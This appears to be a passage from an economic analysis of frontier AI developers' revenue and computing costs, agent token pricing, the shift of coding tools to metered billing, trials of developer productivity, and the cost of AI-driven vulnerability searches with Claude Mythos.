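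Some of the research also benefits competitors, who can hire the same people, read the same papers and see which approaches succeeded. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese developer MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI doubts that copying favors smaller developers very much, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, and larger companies copy smaller ones too. But when research helps a rival catch up, the model it was meant to improve sells for less time.

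Because customers and research both carry over, comparing a company's research in one period with its earnings in the next is more informative. Anthropic's accounts allow this for 2026, and the result is very different from GPT-5's. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left after paying for all its computing. Even on the unrealistic assumptions that all of that computing served customers and that all $10.6 billion Anthropic spent in the second quarter, including marketing and rent, went on development, it would have repaid that spending in four and a half months. If only 40% of the computing served customers, as Dylan Patel estimates for frontier developers, the surplus after paying for that share was about $13 billion. The second quarter's research computing cost about $3.4 billion, which Anthropic would have earned back in less than a month, before counting researchers' pay.

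This calculation leaves out the third quarter's overheads and the payments to cloud partners, and it covers a period of unusually fast growth. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year. If research computing grew that fast while the surplus only doubled each year, research computing would use up the whole surplus in about fourteen months.

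## What software companies pay for coding tools

Anthropic can repeat its third-quarter surplus only if its customers keep buying, and a good part of what they buy is help with writing software. In its funding announcements, Anthropic put revenue from Claude Code, its coding agent, at about $500 million a year in September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026. But many buyers started on subsidized plans or with loose budgets, so their early spending may not show what they will pay once they examine the bill.

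### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A question to a chat assistant might use 500 tokens, and the answer another 500. A coding agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one job. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program running it resends everything from the job so far at each step. *FlowPlan* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way for agents to plan their work, explains that token use therefore grows with both the number of calls and the amount of earlier material in each one.

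If a job starts with C tokens of instructions and code, and every step adds another a tokens, a job of n steps makes the model process this much input:

n × C + a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose the agent starts with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. The model writes 400 of those, and the rest are test results and file contents. The table uses the Fable 5.2 rates of $8 per million tokens for fresh input, 20 cents for cached input and $40 for output.

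| | One chat question | 50-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input processed | 500 tokens | 2.95 million | 10.9 million |
| Output | 500 tokens | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Price | 2.4 cents | $2.23 | $5.40 |
| Price without the cache discount | 2.4 cents | $24.40 | $88.80 |

Doubling a job's length multiplies the input by 3.7 and the price by 2.4. The price rises more slowly than the input because of caching, although *FlowPlan* points out that the model still processes every token.

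Measurements of real agents fit this pattern. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used orders of magnitude more tokens than chat, and that input made up most of the cost even with caching. In the 50-step example, input accounts for 64% of the price. *Tokenomics* (2026) tracked a system of several AI agents that shared the work on 30 programming tasks. Reviewing the code took 59% of the tokens on average, far more than writing the first version. The sample is small and comes from one system, but it suggests that buyers mostly pay for checking and correcting code.

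A better model can therefore cost less per job, even at a higher price per token. If it costs twice as much per token but finishes a job in 50 steps instead of its rival's 100, the job costs $4.46 instead of $5.40. This is one reason software companies keep paying for the newest models when older ones cost much less per token.

### From flat fees to metered bills

GitHub Copilot went on sale in 2022 for $10 a month, when it mostly suggested the next few lines of code. GitHub later capped the number of requests customers could make to the more expensive models. That worked poorly once Copilot could act as an agent, because a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount. GitHub (2026) called the old system "no longer sustainable" when it announced metered billing in April 2026. Microsoft had already paused new sign-ups for some individual plans, according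 to Neowin's *It's official* (2026).

From June 1, each monthly Copilot plan came with credits equal to its price, which customers spend at the published API rates. Anthropic still sells plans with a fixed allowance to individuals and small teams, but Sacra reports that it charges larger companies for each seat plus every token they use.

| Plan in 2026 | Monthly price per user | Use that the price covers |
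|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | $10 | $10 at API prices |
| Copilot Business | $19 | $19 at API prices |
| Copilot Enterprise | $39 | $39 at API prices |
| Claude Pro | $20 | An allowance |
| Claude Max | $100 or $200 | A larger allowance |
| Claude Team | $25 or $125 | An allowance that depends on the seat |
| Claude Enterprise | From $20 | None, since all use costs extra at API prices |

A Copilot Business seat now includes enough credits for about six bug fixes a month at $3.20 each. A company can pool its credits, so 100 seats cover about 590 fixes, whoever runs them. When the credits run out, the company can pay for more or stop. Before June, users who hit the limit could continue with a cheaper model.

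To soften the change, GitHub gave existing business customers extra credits for three months, which brought total credits to $30 a seat on the Business plan and $70 on Enterprise. When that offer ended, included use fell by 37% on Business and 44% on Enterprise. Ordinary code suggestions remained unmetered, so programmers who never used the agent would have noticed little difference.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a preview billed by the token, and added it to its flat-rate plans within a few months. Some subscribers kept it running day and night, and in August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Anthropic later returned to metered billing for large companies. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* describes how both companies moved business customers from very large discounts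 to full API prices in the spring of 2026, and released new frontier models at higher API prices in April.

Willison suspects they did this because coding agents had finally given them a product that businesses would pay a lot for. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but only about 50 million, or 5.6%, paid for a consumer subscription. At $20 a month, those subscriptions would bring in $12 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was already well above that yearly rate in the first quarter of 2026, and most of it came from metered use.

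The metered share of Anthropic's revenue, though, fell from 83% in 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), which cites the notes to the prospectus. Subtracting the first-half figures from Sacra's nine-month totals gives about 78% for the third quarter. Subscriptions include individual plans and seat fees from businesses, and both probably grew as Claude Code spread. Most of Anthropic's revenue was already metered before 2026, so the big change for its business customers was the loss of their discounts.

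### Cursor's trouble as a reseller

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, became popular by offering models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others in one place. In June 2025, it changed its $20 plan from 500 fast requests a month to $20 worth of use at API prices. Some customers used up their monthly allowance within days and got unexpected charges. In *Clarifying Our Pricing*, a July post, the company apologized and offered refunds.

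Cursor could not afford a price war with Anthropic, which was both its supplier and its competitor. When a subscriber used the full $20 allowance, Cursor had nothing left to pay its staff unless its suppliers gave it a discount. Anthropic could sell the same programmer a flat-rate plan and spend perhaps 25 cents to serve each dollar of use at API prices. If both companies offered $40 of use for $20, Anthropic would spend $10 and keep $10, while Cursor, without a discount, would spend $40 and lose $20.

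Other companies that build on Claude have the same problem. Sacra relays a report that Spellbook, which sells contract review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling its own legal product.

Cursor responded by training models for its own use. It built one of them, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining, so Cursor only had to pay to adapt the model to programming.

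Cursor's reported gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, so it spent $123 for every $100 of revenue. If all $123 went to other companies' models, and Cursor moved half of the work to a model that cost a quarter as much to run, its spending would fall to about $77 and its margin would rise to 23%. The frontier developers would lose $61.50 in sales, and about $47 of surplus if they earned the 77% serving margin that Dylan Patel's estimate implies for Anthropic.

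Cursor could still send Claude the hardest jobs, for which a better model is worth the most. But if resellers handle the routine work themselves, a frontier developer has to recover its development costs from fewer tokens. This makes programmers who buy Claude Code directly more valuable to Anthropic.

### Who pays, and how much

Claude Code's run-rate revenue grew from $500 million to $2.5 billion in five months, or about 38% a month. Anthropic reported total run-rate revenue of $14 billion in the same February announcement, so Claude Code accounted for a little under a fifth of the total. That share understates how much customers spent on coding, since Anthropic also sold Claude through the API for use in Cursor, Copilot and many companies' internal tools.

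A small group of large organizations provides most of the money. Tully noted that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 30, 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. Together they spent $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total. Sacra puts the number of smaller customers at about 40 million, and they spent an average of about $230 each.

| Spending with Anthropic over twelve months | Customers |
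|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | About 10,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | About 1,650 |
| More than $10 million | About 250 |

The counts in the table come from totals that Rijo took from the amended prospectus. The 10,000 customers in the first row spent at most about $10 billion in total, so the other 1,900 must have spent at least $16 billion, roughly 46% of Anthropic's revenue for the year.

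Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%. In the third quarter their share was 21%, an average of about $700 million each. Losing one of them would have cut revenue by about 4%. At a serving margin of 77%, it would also have reduced adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion by about $550 million, unless Anthropic could sell the freed computing to someone else. It probably could while chips are scarce.

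Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage rules or commercial terms. It would lose some of that revenue by enforcing them.

Spending per person is as uneven as spending per company. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Wallstreetcn reports that the top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. Coding agents can bring in a lot of revenue from a few users, but a finance department that wants to cut its bill can easily identify those users.

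### What 900% retention means

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much in total, counting those who left as zero. Most software companies would be pleased with 120%. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's figure at 140%, and 170% at most.

The 900% figure excludes Pro and Max subscribers because, according to Anthropic, a fixed monthly fee can't show whether a customer is using more or less. That is sensible for measuring growth in use, but it means the figure isn't evidence of whether individual subscribers stay.

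Net revenue retention is also weaker evidence than it looks about whether businesses stay. Suppose 100 customers each paid $1 a year ago, and since then 40 have left, 50 still pay $1, and ten pay $85 each. The group now pays $900, so net retention is 900% even though 40% of the customers have left. Gross revenue retention, which ignores increases, would be 60%. Anthropic probably isn't losing customers at anything like that rate, but net retention can't rule it out.

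Much of the growth can also happen only once. A company with 1,000 programmers that tried Claude Code with 50 of them, and now gives it to 450, has a retention rate of 900% even if its spending per programmer hasn't changed. The next year it can add at most 550 more, which would give a rate of 222%. After that, it will spend more only if each programmer uses more tokens or the price goes up.

Anthropic's growth also suggests that its retention will fall. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, and four quarters at that pace would multiply revenue by about 4.7. Since that includes revenue from new customers, retention would have to fall below 470% within a year unless growth sped up again. A company could still easily recover its development costs at a small fraction of that rate, as long as existing customers did not start spending less.

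Contracts guarantee little of this revenue. On September 30, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, up from $10.8 billion in June. The $13.8 billion is less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Rolfes, an analyst who spoke to Morningstar for *How Anthropic makes money*, called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Most customers could cut their use next month without breaching a contract.

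### Contests, caps and overspent budgets

Some spending in 2026 reflected how managers rewarded their staff, so it is a poor guide to what the work was worth. In April, The Information reported that Meta's employees were competing to see who could use the most tokens. They used 60 trillion in 30 days. At Fable 5.2's prices, that would cost about $45 million with the 50-step job's mix of tokens, or about $86 million with the mix from the $3.20 bug fix. Meta may have paid less if it got discounts or used its own models for part of the work.

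Suppose a programmer who doesn't see the bill has an agent do four jobs, worth $50, $20, $5 and $1 to the employer. Each costs $3.20, so the employer pays $12.80 for $76 of work. An employer that checked would drop the last job and pay $9.60 for $75 of work, which would cut the seller's revenue from that programmer by a quarter. Uncontrolled spending therefore overstates how much companies will buy once they check, even when they would pay ten times the price for the best jobs.

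A cap on individual spending would affect very few people. Anthropic's figure of $13 a day comes to about $270 a month per programmer. If 100 programmers spend that much on average and the top five spend $1,500 each, those five account for 28% of the total. A monthly limit of $500 per person would cut the company's bill by at least 18%, and most of the programmers would never reach it.

Companies had begun to think about such limits by the middle of 2026. Uber had used up its annual AI budget within a few months, and Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organizations had pulled back because of the cost. Forrester advised its clients to resist long contracts. Altman told CNBC that the worry about cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

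The same article cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had saved them less than 10% of their costs. The survey covers all uses of AI, not just coding tools, and a small saving can still be several times what the AI cost. It is better evidence that AI fell short of companies' expectations than that AI cost more than it saved.

Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which makes it easier to stay within a budget. Customers would have to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. Their usage will show whether companies had been holding back useful work because of the price or had already done most of the work worth paying for.

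The third-quarter slowdown doesn't settle this either. Mowshowitz attributes it largely to model quality, since users disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer. If he is right about quality, some customers moved their spending to OpenAI, so Anthropic couldn't rely on their revenue even though they were still willing to pay for a coding agent.

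### Whether the tools save enough time

A programmer who costs an employer $100 an hour has to save five hours a month, or about 3% of 160 working hours, to justify a $500 bill. The average bill of $270 requires saving less than three hours, and the heaviest users' bills of $1,500 require fifteen. A flat $19 fee took eleven minutes of saved time to earn back, so hardly anyone had a reason to check whether it did, but metered bills are large enough to make the savings worth measuring.

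The best-known measurement was discouraging. METR, which runs the task-length tests, held a randomized trial in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

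The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They knew their code extremely well, and the tools were far weaker than today's. Still, the gap between what they believed and what happened is a reason to distrust any survey that asks programmers how much time AI saves them, including the internal surveys companies use to defend their budgets.

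METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks, ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

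METR thinks the true savings were larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

The table applies these results to a programmer who spends 80 hours a month on work that AI could help with and runs up a $500 bill.

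| Trial result | Hours saved per month | Value at $100 an hour | After the $500 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% longer (2025) | −15.2 | −$1,520 | −$2,020 |
| 4% shorter (new programmers, 2026) | 3.2 | $320 | −$180 |
| 18% shorter (returning programmers, 2026) | 14.4 | $1,440 | +$940 |

The break-even point is a saving of 6.25%, and the two groups in the second trial are on either side of it. Even an 18% saving would fall just short of covering a $1,500 bill. Someone who spends that much probably hands whole jobs to agents and saves more than 18%, but neither trial measured that way of working.

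An older and much larger set of trials, reported in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024), found bigger gains. The trials covered nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, some of whom were randomly assigned to get Copilot's code suggestions. Developers with Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a company's code). The estimate is imprecise, and the number of pull requests is a rough measure of useful work, but if the gain was anywhere near that large, a $19 seat was worth many times its price.

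The company also has to get something it wants from the saved hours. If programmers spend half of the saved time on work that nobody needed, the tool must save ten hours instead of five to cover a $500 bill. Time spent reading and correcting the agent's code also reduces the saving, and the programmer who runs the agent isn't always the one who reads the code.

The trials lag well behind the products. On METR's task-length tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 had the same chance on twelve-hour tasks. A software company doesn't need a trial to justify paying an agent $50 for a day's work, provided the work was worth doing. It is harder for the seller to tell how many such jobs a company has.

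Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or $3.3 billion a month. Coding tools alone could have covered that with 12 million programmers at $270 a month each, 6.6 million at $500, or 2.2 million at $1,500. Anthropic has many other customers, so it doesn't need that many programmers. Still, at the average bill of 2026, supporting one frontier AI developer would take a very large share of the world's programmers, and several developers are competing for them. Sellers need each programmer to hand over more work to the tools, which would raise the spending that a cap would limit.

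Willison notes that business customers usually sign for a year. Most of those that accepted full API prices in the spring of 2026 will therefore decide in the spring of 2027 whether to renew. By then they will have a year of itemized bills and a choice of cheaper models.

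## What software companies pay for AI that finds bugs

A company can try out the code that a coding agent writes, but when it pays for a search for security flaws, it doesn't know beforehand whether there are any to find. If none turn up, it can't tell whether the code is sound or the search was poor. Sellers also can't offer the tool to everyone, because criminals could use it to find flaws too. Both problems affected the sale of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and the source of most of the evidence on what bug-finding costs.

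### Free credits, then a falling price

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could use) to put on general sale. Instead, it gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large organizations, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. About 150 more organizations joined in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

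The $100 million in credits would pay for 5,000 searches at $20,000 each, roughly what Anthropic spent searching one operating system. The credits equal about 0.6% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and they cost the company less than $100 million because they count tokens at the selling price. Heavy use in the first months is poor evidence of what customers would pay, because they weren't paying.

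Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer of the safeguards that block security work. Both have the same starting price, so Anthropic charges vetted security teams nothing extra for an ability it withholds from other customers.

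Large companies can also use the model without going through the vetting. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company's code-scanning product, Claude Security, has been able to run on Mythos since August. Customers see the flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model their own instructions. They pay their usual token rates, with no separate fee.

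### The bug that cost $50

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for bugs. The model first rated each file in a program by how likely it was to contain a serious bug. The researchers then started many separate runs, each on a different file, and used one more run to filter out unimportant reports. About 1,000 runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which many video services rely on, cost about $10,000.

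The most serious OpenBSD flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the run that found it cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the 1,000 runs would succeed. To be sure of finding the flaw, a buyer would have had to pay for all 1,000 runs.

A buyer setting a budget has to divide the cost of a run by its chance of success. At $20 a run and one success in 1,000 runs, finding the flaw costs $20,000 on average. The buyer also doesn't know which programs contain such a flaw. If one in five does, finding one takes five of these searches on average, or $100,000. The average cost per finding is lower if the buyer also counts less serious ones. If the OpenBSD search produced 40 findings in all, each cost about $500.

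Some of the skeptics' figures have the same weakness. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that two cheaper public models took two minutes and $0.75 to produce eight findings, two of which matched flaws Anthropic had showcased. It advises buyers not to pay extra for Mythos. But the tester presumably chose code already known to contain a flaw, and Anthropic had paid $20,000 for that knowledge.

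### What a month of searching cost Tenable

Tenable, a security company that sells conventional vulnerability scanners, tested Mythos as a member of Project Glasswing. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* put the cost of running the model as a continuous scanner at about $41,700 a month per employee, or close to $500,000 a year, and called this prohibitive.

Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published in August, makes the figure look less alarming. The figure is the cost of one engineer's use in June, when the engineer ran 71 searches on 37 sets of code. Tenable calculated it at the list prices of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

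| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input saved to the cache | 1.99 billion | $12.50 | $24,839 |
| Input reread from the cache | 7.77 billion | $1 | $7,774 |
| Output | 0.15 billion | $50 | $7,266 |
| Other input | 0.18 billion | $10 | $1,839 |
| **Total** | **10.1 billion** | | **$41,718** |

Most of the bill came from files and test results that the agent read for the first time, because saving input to the cache costs a quarter more than ordinary input. The total comes to about $1,130 per codebase. Half of the runs cost $47 or less, but the average was $588 and the most expensive cost just over $9,000, so a few searches of large services made up most of the total.

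This engineer was also a heavy user. Tenable's 11 specialists used a little over 40 billion tokens in a month of testing. If the engineer was one of them, the other ten averaged about 3 billion tokens each, which would cost roughly $12,400 with the same mix of tokens. The engineer's work would have cost about $104,000 at Mythos Preview's rates. At Mythos 5.2's rates it would cost about $28,700, if the cache discounts match Fable 5.2's and saving input to the cache still costs a quarter extra.

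Whether $41,718 of tokens is a good buy depends on what the engineer would have done without them. Tenable says the system makes one senior researcher as productive as five. If a senior researcher costs $25,000 a month, four more would cost $100,000, so the tokens would save about $58,000. The company would break even if the system let one researcher do the work of about 2.7. A company that would never have hired the other four saves nothing, although it may still want the extra security.

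One pass isn't enough, because the model finds different flaws each time. Tenable saw the number of findings and their severity ratings vary by as much as 30% between identical passes. It estimates that each pass finds half as many new flaws as the one before, and recommends three passes. Suppose a service contains eight flaws that the model can find, and each pass costs $588.

| Pass | New flaws found | Cost of each new flaw |
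|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | $147 |
| Second | 2 | $294 |
| Third | 1 | $588 |
| Fourth | 0.5 on average | $1,176 |

A company that judges the tool by how many flaws it finds will stop buying after a few passes, even if it can easily afford more. After that, its spending depends on how often its code changes, since Tenable suggests repeating the search on a schedule and after major changes to a service.

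### Checking the findings costs more than finding them

Someone has to work out whether each reported flaw is real, how serious it is and how to fix it. Suppose a $20,000 search produces 40 reports. A specialist takes three hours to check each one at $200 an hour, for a total of $24,000. Ten of the flaws are worth fixing, and each takes a programmer 16 hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $16,000. The whole job costs $60,000, of which the AI company gets a third.

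| What the buyer counts | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|
| The one lucky run, as in the OpenBSD case | Under $50 |
| The search, divided among all 40 reports | $500 |
| The search, divided among the ten flaws worth fixing | $2,000 |
| The search, the checking and the fixing, divided among those ten | $6,000 |

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* estimates that finding a vulnerability worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars, which is consistent with the third row. Making the search free would cut the buyer's total cost by only a third, so price cuts alone may not sell many more searches.

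Buyers might pay more for a frontier model than for a cheaper one that finds just as many bugs if the frontier model's reports are more accurate. If it found the same ten flaws but produced only 12 reports, checking them would cost $7,200 instead of $24,000. The buyer could then pay up to $16,800 more for that search and be no worse off.

Checking is already the limit on what Anthropic can do for free. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can use and change. As of November 2, the count looked like this:

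| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, often as volunteers, received 1,862 of the reports after an outside review and 3,225 without one. Between late May and early November, the security firms reviewed about 27 possible flaws a day while Anthropic's models added about 91. At the firms' pace, reviewing the reports that nobody outside Anthropic has seen would take nearly three years, even if the models found nothing more.

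VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical and gives only 217 fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to how each side counts. Maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger lists only 217 as "fixed". Even 629 is about 12% of the flaws reported. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but both counts support its point that discovery has run far ahead of repair.

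The model's severity ratings add to the work. Carlini and colleagues found that Anthropic's paid reviewers agreed exactly with the model on 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers and independent scorers were much less convinced. Of 27 published flaws that Help Net Security describes, the model rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. The outsiders knew more about how people use each program, which often determines how dangerous a flaw is. A security team that followed the model's ranking would spend some of its most expensive hours on minor problems.

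In a July survey of more than 80 senior American security leaders, also reported by Help Net Security, 37% said their biggest obstacle was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to invest next in more scanning. The sample is small and the firm that ran the survey sells software security products, but the answers fit Tenable's experience.

### Firefox, curl and the supply of old bugs

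Paying customers fix flaws faster than volunteers because they employ people to work on their own code. According to the May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), business customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They did this with Opus 4.7, which is generally available, so many buyers may not need Mythos.

The same update reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. It also reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with the earlier Opus 4.6.

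The result was very different for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and after hours of checking, the maintainers confirmed only one, of low severity. Several AI scanners had already checked curl's code. Anthropic later sent another batch of reports, and VulnCheck says the maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 that are now public, rated six as low severity and had not yet judged the other nine. Cornelißen could not check these numbers, which come from a social media post by curl's lead developer. Since October 26, curl has required flaws of low and medium severity to be reported publicly, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche" of reports.

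Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined how much of this success was due to the model. The June review found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known flaws into working attacks, but its gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Public disclosures of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations had also begun spending far more on finding flaws, partly with Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage is probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter, which would save human labor.

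The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, goes further, saying it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer also saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. Neither opinion comes from a controlled comparison. The Firefox results are some evidence that Mythos is better, since Opus 4.6 had already searched a version of the same browser, though Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time.

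Each successful search also shrinks the product's future market. Old programs contain flaws that accumulated over decades, and once a company fixes one, nobody will pay to find it again. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, distinguishes this stock of old flaws from the flow of new ones that programmers add. Suppose a program starts with 400 serious flaws, programmers add 40 at the start of each later year, and an annual search finds seven-eighths of the flaws present. The first search would find 350 flaws, and the second would find about 79.

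| Year | Flaws before the search | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 350 |
| 2 | 90 | 79 |
| 3 | 51 | 45 |
| Later years | About 46 | 40 |

The search costs the seller about as much every year, but by the third year it finds 87% fewer flaws. If each flaw found is worth $10,000 to the buyer, the most the buyer would pay drops from $3.5 million to about $450,000. That may still be several times the price, so this buyer would probably keep paying, but a buyer whose code had 20 flaws at the start might not.

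There are early signs that the supply of unreported bugs is shrinking. VulnCheck reports that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. Some of the jump may come from late bookkeeping, because Anthropic updates its ledger of findings in occasional batches. Garrity (2026), who writes VulnCheck's analyses, had already counted 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them. Many people are now searching the same popular programs with similar tools, and only the first to find a bug has something to sell.

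A better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, which restores part of the supply of findable flaws, as may have happened with Firefox. This gives software companies a reason to pay for each new generation, but only as long as each one is noticeably better at finding flaws.

### Bug bounties and specialist audits

Companies paid for bug-finding long before AI could do it, so the older prices are a useful guide to what they might pay now. The Internet Governance Project says that finding a critical flaw used to take thousands or tens of thousands of dollars' worth of a researcher's time. It values the market for bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report real flaws, at about $1.2 billion in 2024 and relays a forecast of almost $4 billion by 2032. These figures are rough, because market estimates of this kind vary a lot and the project's article prints prompts that its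 author apparently gave to an AI model.

With a bounty, the researcher bears the risk of finding nothing, whereas a company pays for a metered AI search even if the search finds nothing. If a bounty is $10,000 per flaw and a search costs $20,000, the search is cheaper when it finds more than two flaws that would have earned the bounty. A company with neglected code is better off buying the search, while a well-checked project like curl would do better to wait for outside researchers, provided it has the capacity to check their reports.

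That condition has become hard to meet. If a bounty program receives 1,000 reports, ten of them real, and checking each report takes $600 of a specialist's time, checking costs $600,000, six times the $100,000 the company pays in rewards. Górny (2026), who maintains packages for the Linux distribution Gentoo, writes in *The next circle of security hell*, surely exaggerating, that "pretty much every bug bounty was discontinued" because of junk reports. The cost of handling such reports is still a good reason to close a program. The Internet Governance Project expects the surviving programs to pay for a flaw together with a tested fix.

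In a specialist audit, a company pays experts to examine its code or try to break into its systems. It pays for their time whatever they find, so an audit is a closer comparison for an AI search. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, claimed that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (simulated attacks) in under three weeks. If a year of such testing costs $300,000 and three weeks of a tester's time costs about $17,000, the company could pay up to $283,000 for the tokens without being worse off. Tenable's heaviest user would have spent about $29,000 in three weeks. On these numbers, buyers keep most of the gain, and Anthropic could charge much more.

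The comparison overstates the AI's value, though, because few companies want to buy 17 years of penetration testing every year. Many companies also order audits because a customer or regulator demands one, and auditors must show results that others can reproduce. Tenable argues that a model whose findings change from run to run won't satisfy auditors. Companies will therefore have to keep spending some of their security budget on audits even if AI finds more flaws per dollar.

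### Who gains and who pays

An attacker needs only one flaw, so fixing the last few flaws is much more valuable than fixing the first few. Suppose a program has 40 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one. The table shows what happens if each search finds half of the remaining flaws and the company fixes them all.

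| Passes completed | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 88% |
| 2 | 10 | 65% |
| 3 | 5 | 41% |
| 4 | 2.5 on average | 23% |

The third pass finds a quarter as many flaws as the first, but it lowers the risk of a break-in by more than twice as much. If a break-in would cost the company $1 million, the third pass is worth about $240,000 to it. A company that values passes this way would buy more searching than Tenable recommends and pay well above today's prices.

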